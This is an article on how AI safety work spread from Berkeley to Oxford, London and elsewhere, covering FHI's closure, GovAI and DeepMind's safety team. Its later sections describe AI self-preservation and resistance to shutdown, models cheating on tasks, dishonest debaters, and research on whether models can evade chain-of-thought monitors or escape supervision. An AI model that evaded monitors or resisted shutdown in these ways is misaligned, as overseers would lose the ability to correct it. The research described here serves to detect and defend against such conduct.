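# AI safety work outside the San Francisco Bay Area: London, Oxford, Boston, Washington and other centres

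## Background: how AI safety work gathered in Berkeley

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. In the late 2010s, much of this work took place in and around Berkeley, a university city across the bay from San Francisco. Since then, London has gained a large government institute, company safety teams and training programmes, and people also build AI safety careers in Oxford, Boston, Washington and several smaller places.

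The term "AI safety" has broader and narrower meanings. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from the simplest definition, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. A study of gender bias in hiring software would count. They argue that this definition doesn't fit the way many safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work. Most of the people who gathered in Berkeley were concerned more narrowly with catastrophes, including human extinction, from systems far more capable than any that then existed. Dangers on that scale are usually called existential risks.

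Alignment is the technical side of the problem, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. An alignment researcher might, for example, look for signs of deception in a model. In *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Kaste asks how companies that build something smarter than themselves can keep it on our side. AI governance is the study and making of laws, standards and institutions for AI, such as a rule requiring companies to check their models for deception.

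Many of the people came from two overlapping movements. The rationalist community is the social and intellectual network that grew around LessWrong, a website for essays on reasoning and AI risk. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, and many of its members decided that their careers and donations would do the most good in work on AI risk. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety merged into one community through career advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, the journalist Casey Newton (2026) calls existential risk a former "fringe obsession of Bay Area rationalists", which is a fair description of the American part of this history but omits the English part.

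### The first arrivals

The oldest organisation in the Berkeley cluster, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its current name in 2013. Its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins, originally wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that the values of such a system would be a problem in their own right. The institute turned most of its research to that problem more than a decade before anyone called it "alignment".

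In February 2005 the institute moved to Silicon Valley. The Alignment Forum's *The SF Bay Area*, a history that community members wrote and edited, preserves the notice in which the institute said it was moving for better contact with donors and the chance to find staff and collaborators. The area had no school of safety research to attract it at the time.

Other groups followed the institute or grew out of it. Yudkowsky's essays over the following years led to LessWrong. In 2012 Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* describes as a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches techniques for reasoning and for acting on one's goals. CFAR's workshops also brought people to California. According to the Alignment Forum history, CFAR's 2017 impact report found that moving to the Bay Area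 because of CFAR was one of the strongest predictors of a participant's "increase in expected impact". The finding shows what CFAR regarded as success, but it deserves some suspicion because CFAR was assessing its own alumni, and those who moved were probably the most committed already.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to effective altruism, completed its move from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, grew out of GiveWell and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours decided in May 2016 to move from Britain to the Bay Area and had visas for its whole team by April 2017. It was back in Britain in 2019.

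By July 2022, MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, about $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds and just under $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Open Philanthropy thus gave about nine-tenths of the three funders' total.

### The university, the shared offices and the companies

AI safety work in Berkeley gained academic standing in 2016, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years for a Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Its leader, Stuart Russell, is co-author of one of the most widely used textbooks on AI. Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in the grant write-up, *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI*. It wanted safety to become a normal part of academic computer science, believed that new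 university centres often help new fields to form, and knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused than Russell on the risks it cared about. It estimated a 50% chance that, after two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

One of CHAI's proposed topics was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want by watching what they do, so that no programmer has to write the goal down. Even CHAI was only partly based in Berkeley, since four of the seven researchers whom the write-up lists alongside Russell worked at Cornell or the University of Michigan.

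A second wave came around 2021. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does applied alignment research, created and ran Constellation, an office it shared with staff of MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Research Center, another alignment nonprofit. Researchers there might share an office with their funder and with rival groups. Redwood's board at the time included Holden Karnofsky, a head of Open Philanthropy, and Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center. METR, which tests how well AI models can carry out long tasks without human help, began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center.

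Constellation later became a separate organisation. Redwood's first chief executive, Nate Thomas, left that post to run it, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*, and Nicole Ross has since taken over as interim chief executive. Constellation occupies four floors of an office building in downtown Berkeley, according to its job advertisement *Site Operations Lead*, which lists METR, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the American and British government institutes among the places where its former participants now work. Its staff page also lists programme managers who came from the UK AI Security Institute, a research centre in Cambridge, England, and the London arm of MATS, a fellowship that pairs trainee researchers with mentors.

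Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, opened another shared office in Berkeley in August 2021 and closed it in March 2023. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, which consists mostly of internal messages by the office's managers, Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, puts the running costs at about $110,000 a month for rent, food and contractors, excluding staff time. It estimates that 500 to 600 people used the office, including party guests. The office closed because Habryka had lost confidence that the surrounding network was doing good, not because of a lack of demand. His doubts grew much stronger when FTX collapsed in November 2022, because the cryptocurrency exchange's founder had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors.

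Lightcone kept a larger project, Lighthaven, a campus for conferences, retreats and residential programmes. It had bought a hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, and converted it into the campus. A Lightcone commenter in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* called the hotel extremely run-down. *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings* lists seven buildings and prices of roughly $100 to $250 per person per day for retreats and conferences, with large discounts, sometimes to nothing, for events that Lightcone thinks good for the world. The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025) presents Lighthaven as the place where rationalists regularly meet figures from the technology industry.

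That industry was a short train ride away in San Francisco, where OpenAI started in 2015 and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Safety researchers could find well-paid jobs there close to the frontier models, the most capable general models of the day, and the companies' critics and employees went to the same parties. Habryka believed that the safety community's ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and London's DeepMind, and he was far from proud of it. The number of nonprofits also kept growing. After a doctorate at Berkeley, Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, which had more than a dozen employees when TIME published *Dan Hendrycks* in 2023.

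### Jobs, ideas and social life, 2017 to 2022

The years from 2017 to 2022 are the natural baseline for judging later change, because by the end of 2022 most of these institutions existed but the large government programmes did not. In that period, "concentration in Berkeley" could mean three separate things, and each could change without the others.

Berkeley had MIRI, CFAR, CHAI, Redwood and the shared offices, and San Francisco had OpenAI, Anthropic and the main funder. Outside the Bay Area, people who wanted to do alignment research full-time had few employers to choose from besides DeepMind and universities.

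Research ideas are harder to locate. Lightcone built both the 2017 version of LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, according to EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, so the two websites that hosted much of the argument about alignment were based in Berkeley, though anyone could read them. MIRI also paid for groups around the world to run their own workshops on its research problems, under the name MIRIx, which spread Berkeley's research questions without relocating any jobs. An announcement by Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, for a talk on the culture of the field describes a community whose members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations and share many convictions. A new office in London could therefore employ a hundred people without changing the field's ideas much.

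People living in Berkeley probably had better access to new ideas. One LessWrong commenter of the period, quoted in the Alignment Forum history, thought that in-person discussions, at CFAR workshops for example, were far ahead of anything in blog posts. If so, readers in Oxford or Boston were relying on outdated ideas. The claim is one person's impression, and nobody seems to have tested it.

Rationalists also had a social life in Berkeley, built around shared houses, seasonal rituals and friends within walking distance. In July 2017 the blogger Scott Alexander advertised a three-bedroom house for $4,100 a month on Ward Street, which was fast becoming the centre of the Berkeley scene. An organiser of LessWrong meetups wrote in early 2018 that moving to the Bay was one of the best things a person could do about existential risk, because it put them among hundreds of like-minded people and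 possible collaborators. But one account of the community's winter solstice gathering described people arriving on a promise of community and finding a lot of loneliness and a few well-connected individuals whose time everybody wanted. The pandemic then scattered many residents in 2020, so the Berkeley community with which other centres are compared was itself changing.

Habryka's messages are the best evidence that the three kinds of concentration can work against one another. Habryka wrote that as money and jobs arrived, recruitment by effective altruists displaced much of the local rationalist community, and competition to be in the inner circle got a lot worse. Habryka admitted giving in to pressure to keep interesting but socially awkward people out of the Lightcone office. Many alignment researchers told Habryka that they found it hard to think clearly in the Berkeley milieu, and that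 distance from it had improved their work. Habryka did not know whether their output had in fact improved, and suspected that some of the unhappiness came from an ordinary dislike of seeing one's scene become professional.

### What already existed elsewhere

Berkeley never dominated AI safety research, broadly defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University in Washington, counts about 31,270 academic articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022. According to ETO's *AI safety*, 36% had American authors, 20% European and 12% Chinese. British authors, who are included in the European total, appear on 2,375 articles, or 8%, compared with 11,170 for American authors. Carnegie Mellon University, in Pittsburgh, produced more articles than any other organisation. Britain's output grew by 227% over those years and America's by 181%, though Britain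 started from a much smaller base.

These figures are a poor measure of MIRI's kind of work. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts research on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias, while much of Berkeley's output appeared as forum posts, which an index of journal articles would miss. The forums don't cover the whole field either. In 2022 a LessWrong overview, *My understanding of what everyone in technical alignment is doing and why*, surveyed the research groups. David Krueger, who led a group at Cambridge in England, replied that it had left out the academics. He called this a glaring oversight, though not a surprising one on that website, and named groups at MIT, New York University and the University of Toronto as well as one at Berkeley.

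England also had institutions as old as Berkeley's. *The Singularity Wars*, an early guide for outsiders to the small world around the Singularity Institute, introduces seven names, two of them English: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. DeepMind was founded in London in 2010, five years before OpenAI. The Oxford institute ran from 2005 to 2024, according to its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), so it opened in the same year that Yudkowsky's institute moved to California.

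## Oxford's research institutes and their successors

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) under Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who wanted to study humanity's gravest dangers and its possible futures. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter about FHI by the journalist Tom Ough (2025), repeats a local story that the university seated the two men together at a dinner for donors. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point.

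The first grant covered a few people for three years. Anders Sandberg, who joined in January 2006 and stayed until FHI closed, puts Martin's support up to 2012 at £1.3 million. With only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, FHI took on paid work at the edge of its interests. It used European Union money to study the ethics of human enhancement. Later the reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on whether insurers risked failing together because they relied on the same few catastrophe models.

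Money stopped being FHI's main problem after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times the combined amount that Martin's school at Oxford, Amlin and private donors had given by 2016. Just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors.

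Bostrom hired philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists and tried to spare them ordinary academic duties. They had no compulsory teaching, few planning meetings and, over time, less pressure to publish in journals. In exchange they accepted two- or three-year contracts, and Sandberg estimates that only about 30% were extended. From 2018 a Research Scholars Programme gave young researchers two years to find their own subject, and FHI also funded doctoral students from law, engineering, medicine and zoology. But according to Sandberg, the university's appointment rules made it nearly impossible to hire senior people from disciplines other than philosophy.

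### From superintelligence to AI governance

AI became FHI's main subject partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risks in general, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. In 2011 and 2012 FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to do technical safety research, when very few institutions had such posts.

Two claims from this period still underlie much of the argument about AI risk. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, so a very capable machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Bostrom gave the example of an AI that is told to run a paperclip factory and ends up converting the Earth into paperclips.

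FHI's researchers then looked for ways to avoid that outcome. Armstrong worked with Laurent Orseau on "safely interruptible" agents, which learn from experience without learning to prevent a human from stopping them. Owain Evans and two research scholars built a test of whether language models answer truthfully, and large developers were still using it when Ough wrote. Ough also credits Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who had both spent time at FHI, with helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. They did this work after their time at FHI, so the institute's credit is indirect.

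Not everyone at FHI expected advanced AI to be a single machine pursuing a goal. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that companies would more probably build many specialised AI services, which could provide most of the benefits with less of the danger. After FHI closed, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, told Ough he thought AI was developing towards many systems rather than one that breaks out and takes over. He was reluctant to call the older forecast a mistake, because the technology might change direction again.

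The work on governance started from the observation that safe technology is no use if developers have reasons not to use it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build a powerful AI, each of which can move faster by taking less care. If the winner takes everything, the teams have a strong incentive to cut back on safety. Bostrom and two colleagues described a second problem, the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten laboratories each hold a research result that would do harm if anyone published it, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmless. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The risk rises with the number of groups that can act alone, which is an argument for deferring to a shared decision.

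In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe started a Governance of AI Program at FHI, and it grew into the institute's largest team. It published a research agenda for the field, a report on China's AI capabilities, and a proposal for a "windfall clause", under which companies would promise to share any extreme profits from AI widely. FHI also organised the workshop that led to a much-cited 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

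Sandberg, who compiled much of this record, warns that his history is not unbiased. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that much of FHI's research was of low quality and may even have harmed people's understanding of global risk, because it sorted dangers into separate categories such as AI and pandemics and neglected the institutions that produce them all. FHI's researchers usually replied that a small institute could do little about such underlying causes. Ough also raises the possibility that Bostrom's vivid writing made some technology executives more eager to build powerful AI. Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on AI risk.

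### The closure, 2020 to 2024

FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair, Chris Timpson, arrived in 2018. Timpson declined to comment.

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. It occasionally relaxed the freeze after negotiation, but much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Dafoe's governance team left the university in 2021. That August Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the Research Scholars Programme, resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership and criticised his management. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year. At some point FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff said was poorly received. By June 2022 the headcount had fallen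 back to its 2017 level.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent in 1996, aged 23, to a mailing list for people interested in radical human enhancement. In it he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racist slur. Critics including the writer Émile P. Torres took the email and the apology as evidence that concern for the far future had roots in eugenics. The university suspended Bostrom and barred him from contacting colleagues while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

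FHI's senior staff meanwhile discussed appointing a chief executive so that Bostrom would direct only the research. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics department or leaving the university. They did none of these things, partly because they valued the Oxford name. In late 2023, according to the institute's closing statement, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who needed his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April.

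Sandberg blames a slow suffocation by bureaucracy. He describes a small grant that staff could spend only after reading and writing 308 emails, even though the funder and the university had already approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI, was offered philanthropic money to extend it worldwide before the second wave, but the university's procedures made the grant too hard to accept.

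The university has said much less about why it closed FHI. Its spokesperson told the Oxford Times that it made the decision after considering how best to organise its research, as it regularly does, and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work. Bostrom says officials also told him that they lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part.

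Some criticism of FHI's conduct comes from people who worked there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior manager, wrote that it constantly suffered badly for being uncooperative. Ough's November 2024 magazine article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, reports that FHI bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the bill. Cremer thought Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher better than the head of an institute in a political environment. Even Sandberg concedes that FHI neglected university politics, misjudged how colleagues would take its messages and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

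These accounts are compatible. FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it, most of its employees weren't philosophers, and it aimed for influential ideas rather than the papers in prestigious journals that the faculty valued. Better diplomacy might have delayed the closure or secured FHI a new home. The freeze began more than two years before the email surfaced, so the email can't explain it, though it can hardly have helped FHI. The faculty's reasons are still unclear, because almost everyone who has spoken about the closure in detail was on FHI's side of the dispute.

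### The Centre for the Governance of AI moves to London

Dafoe's team, which became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had already left FHI. GovAI says it was founded in 2018 and has been independent since 2021. Ben Garfinkel, another former FHI researcher, now runs it.

GovAI is no longer an Oxford organisation. It moved its British office to King's Cross in central London in April 2025, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and opened a fellowship in Washington that October. Legally, it is an American charity with a British subsidiary. In 2025 its spending almost doubled, to $11.9 million, with Coefficient Giving among the main funders, and its staff grew from about 30 to 40. It reached FHI's peak size within about four years of leaving the university, which lends some support to the complaint that Oxford's rules had been holding the team back, although demand for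 AI policy advice also rose steeply after 2022.

GovAI's work has become more practical than FHI's was. One team advises AI companies on their safety frameworks, the documents in which a company sets out what levels of risk it would consider unacceptable and how it will stay below them. Another tries to turn test results into estimates of harm. Luca Righetti, who started that team, asked what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. He concluded that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. He estimated an expected 12,000 additional deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reached similar middle estimates, but all of them were very uncertain.

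GovAI also took over much of FHI's role in training people. About 18,000 people applied for its three-month fellowships in 2025, and it hosted 81 fellows. By its own count, about 60% of former fellows hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. GovAI says in a job advertisement, *Head of Community and Partnerships*, that it wants its London office to become a central meeting place for the field, which ten years ago would probably have been in Oxford.

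### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a lower-profile neighbour of FHI, started in 2018 under the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Its researchers asked how someone who wants to do the most good should choose between causes, and wrote mostly for academic journals in philosophy, economics and psychology. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, the economist Eva Vivalt describes taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 for GPI's running costs, after earlier support in February 2023.

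GPI's contribution to AI safety was small but serious. Elliott Thornley worked on the shutdown problem, which is that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from turning it off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would still try to do well for as long as it ran, but would have no reason to spend effort lengthening or shortening that time. GPI also published sceptics such as David Thorstad, who argued against the idea that self-improving machines would rapidly become superintelligent and questioned what mathematical theorems about AI seeking power establish.

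Ough's book, published in mid-2025, cited the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as proof that an institute like the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) could survive the Faculty of Philosophy. GPI closed at the end of July that year, and its website gives no reason. The closure removes the best argument that FHI was solely to blame for its own, but blaming the faculty for GPI's closure would be a guess.

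### What remains in Oxford

Some of FHI's researchers stayed in the city. Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* introduced existential risk to a wide public, went to work on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift created and which houses the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. By 2025 Ough also counted Ord among the former FHI staff at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Forethought also employs William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. It comes closest to FHI in subject and staff, and is in Oxford but outside the university.

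Within four months of closing FHI, the university announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising big-picture thinking about AI and human flourishing. Ough noted that the new lab had none of FHI's staff and showed much more respect for classical philosophy.

Engineers and computer scientists now do most of the technical safety research at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two Oxford-led projects in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Nine teams across the country are developing mathematical methods to give numerical guarantees about how AI systems behave in safety-critical settings. Adel Bibi, a machine learning researcher in the engineering department, leads a project on the safety of AI agents that operate computers.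 His project is one of 20 to receive government seed grants of up to £200,000, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*.

The largest new organisation is BOLD, the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab, which the government announced in June 2026. It will share £60 million over six years with a second lab, led by University College London, according to University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026). Jakob Foerster, an Oxford engineering professor, directs BOLD. The lab combines five existing research groups from Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London, according to University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call*. Its partners include Nvidia and AMD.

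BOLD is a general machine learning lab, so it would be a mistake to count its budget as AI safety money. One of its three programmes looks for alternatives to backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, which works backwards from an error to adjust each connection. Another concerns AI that learns alongside people, and the third concerns robots that learn with limited data and computing power. The lab lists safe operation among its aims, and more stable systems might well be safer, but none of the programmes is mainly about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. BOLD also plans to publish its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can use them. Bostrom wrote a paper in 2017 on whether such openness makes AI safer by spreading power or more dangerous by spreading capabilities, and the question is still unresolved.

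### A source of people for other cities

Between April 2024 and July 2025, Oxford lost FHI, GovAI's office and GPI. People can still do a doctorate in AI safety there, join an engineering group or apply to Forethought. For a second or third job, most would probably have to look in London, about an hour away by train. Oxford is still a strong research university with several good safety groups, but it is no longer a hub, meaning a place with enough employers, funders, offices and events to support a whole career.

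Many of its former researchers now work outside Oxford. By November 2025, Jade Leung, who was in Dafoe's team when it started in 2017, was chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Leike led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic, both in San Francisco. Ó hÉigeartaigh became the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and now directs an AI programme at another of the university's centres. GovAI's alumni have gone to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and RAND, an American policy research organisation. GovAI's board includes Helen Toner, interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington.

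A list like this somewhat overstates Oxford's influence, because FHI and GovAI chose people who were already able and interested, and some of them would have reached similar posts anyway. Ough estimates that without FHI the world would still have invented AI governance, but later and with fewer experts.

Oxford may also be losing its place as a source of researchers. FHI's scholarships have ended, and GovAI now trains its fellows in London and Washington. BOLD plans to spread its first intake of 18 doctoral students over three universities, and most of the students will presumably learn to build AI systems rather than govern them.

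## Safety research at London's AI companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company now defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. Hassabis and Legg had met as researchers at University College London. They approached Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Institute's conference in California, but Hassabis, a Londoner, didn't want to move the company there. He thought Britain's universities produced excellent scientists who had few ambitious technology firms to join, so a London start-up could hire them without competing with Silicon Valley companies.

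In a hiring notice from early 2025, Google DeepMind's safety team answers the suspicion that companies do safety research for show by pointing out that DeepMind's founders were already interested in the dangers of AI when they started the company in 2010. At the time, hardly anyone outside the Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked on the subject, and showing an interest in it hurt an entrepreneur's prospects. This is a good argument about the founders but a weaker one about Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014.

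DeepMind's founders made it a condition of the sale that nobody would put the company's technology to military use, according to the Chinese site 虎嗅网's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel：AI发展需哲学视角与伦理框架* (2026). Google has since agreed to let the American military use its AI for any lawful government purpose. The same article describes how DeepMind had less freedom to do pure research after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Google merged its own language-model researchers into the London company and came to depend on the combined group. Hassabis has admitted that commercial competition kept AI from being developed as carefully as he had planned.

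### Google DeepMind's safety teams

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016. Rohin Shah leads the current team, AGI Safety and Alignment, which works on technical ways to prevent severe harm, up to human extinction. In early 2025 its leadership also included Allan Dafoe, who had started the governance programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Legg was its executive sponsor.

In 2024 the team had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who counts as a member, after growing by more than a third in each of two successive years. Extrapolating that pace for two more years gives a team of about 55 to 95. Google funds the whole team. Shah wrote in the 2025 notice that he was unsure whether Open Philanthropy had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had on this one team.

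The team's leaders are flexible about location but expect most people to be most productive in San Francisco or London, according to Farquhar and Shah's *We're hiring! (July 2026)*. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists one of the team's engineering jobs in San Francisco, Mountain View and New York, with a salary of $174,000 to $252,000 a year. For the London version, Google DeepMind asks for three years' experience in software or machine learning and doesn't require a doctorate (*Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, 2026). Candidates may use AI coding agents in the engineering interviews, and Farquhar and Shah expect that most who refuse to use them will fail.

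They also want people who believe that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence. Shah himself doubts that disaster is the default. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he agrees that developers could easily train models to deceive them by accident. But companies train models on tasks that last a week or a month at most, so he would expect a deceptive model to look for ways to cheat on tasks of about that length. Taking over the world requires a much longer-term goal, and he knows of no compelling argument that short-term cheating would usually lead to one. He still thinks that possibility is plausible enough to justify his job. He also says that the good behaviour of current models reassures him little, because people can still follow what those models do.

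### What the team has produced

The 2025 notice listed six things Shah hoped to finish by the end of that year, and he guessed the team would manage four or five. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes public work on at least four of them: a general plan for AGI safety, tests for deceptive abilities, a study of models' written reasoning, and safeguards that read a model's internal activity. A fifth goal was to show that debate between AI systems beats other strong methods on a realistic task, but most of the team's debate experiments were still unpublished in July 2026.

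The work on written reasoning has probably had the most influence. Many models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and a second system can monitor it for signs of bad intentions. Researchers had found that this text often misstates how the model reached its answer, and some concluded that monitoring it was pointless. Shah's team replied that the misstatements mostly occur on easy problems, which a model can solve without writing anything down. On hard enough problems, the model needs the text as working memory, so a model planning a complicated act of sabotage would have to write down at least part of the plan.

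The team tested this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, whose title states the finding. In related tests from 2025, the team checked whether models had the abilities they would need to escape supervision. Five tests measured stealth, and eleven measured how well a model understood its own situation, such as whether it could work out how its developers were monitoring it. None of the models tested reached a worrying level, though much more capable ones have come out since.

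The team acknowledges that the argument implies only that the information must be somewhere in the text, not that a person could understand it. The argument also fails for any design that lets a model do long reasoning internally. The team has proposed a measure that developers can use to check new designs before adopting them. The measure, called opaque serial depth, is roughly the amount of step-by-step computation a model can do without writing anything readable.

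Shah and Farquhar say this work helped produce a tentative agreement among AI companies that readable reasoning is worth keeping. The agreement may not last. In September 2026, Shah and his colleague Anca Dragan wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a worrying decline in the transparency of its reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. They argued that competition weakens companies' reasons to preserve transparency and that regulation could help.

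A second line of work concerns how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides between them. A dishonest debater can exploit this format by breaking an easy question into so many hard ones that its opponent can't find the one containing the error. In the team's "prover-estimator" version, the opponent only has to give a probability for each claim, not pick out the faulty one. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is wrong, but the complexity of its own claims prevents it from doing so. The result is theoretical, and its value depends on whether real models behave like the idealised debaters.

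In one experiment, human fact-checkers judged whether an AI's statements were true. Evidence gathered by a separate AI assistant helped them a lot. When the researchers also showed them the assistant's reasoning and confidence, some trusted it too much and overall accuracy fell.

Until 2024 the team's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a model's internal activity into readable pieces. They tried it on practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of their effort elsewhere. Some worked on probes, small classifiers that read the internal activity and flag signs of misuse, and helped Google install them in Gemini, its main family of models. Others investigated why a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, a behaviour that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts, and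 traced it to ambiguous instructions.

The probes are an example of the team's wider shift towards fixing problems in current models. The team used to avoid Gemini's everyday problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. It now thinks current models may resemble the ones that will soon speed up AI research, so fixing today's faults has a good chance of helping later. Farquhar and Shah admit that their focus on future systems probably made them late to some useful work on present ones.

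This team also did most of the initial work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the kind of document GovAI advises companies on. The team says Google was the first company to include a section on misalignment in such a framework. Later versions added harmful manipulation. Many teams across Google now carry out the framework's assessments.

The first version contained no promises that used the word "commit", and critics called it weak. Shah defends this caution in the Wiblin interview. He says that a few years ago people liked the idea of adding safety research to a model's training data so that the model could help with alignment, whereas many now want to filter it out. A company that had promised to include it would be stuck with a bad policy. He adds that companies drop inconvenient promises anyway, and says he would prefer outside evaluators who have good access and publish what they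 find. His argument is reasonable, but he works for a company that would otherwise have to make the promises.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

*Anthropic Plots Major London Expansion* dates Anthropic's first London office to 2023. By April 2026 the company had more than 200 employees in the city, about 60 of them AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). Those 60 may outnumber DeepMind's entire 2024 AGI safety team across all its offices. The two companies may define a safety researcher differently, but the comparison fits Shah's impression in early 2025 that Anthropic's team was substantially larger than his.

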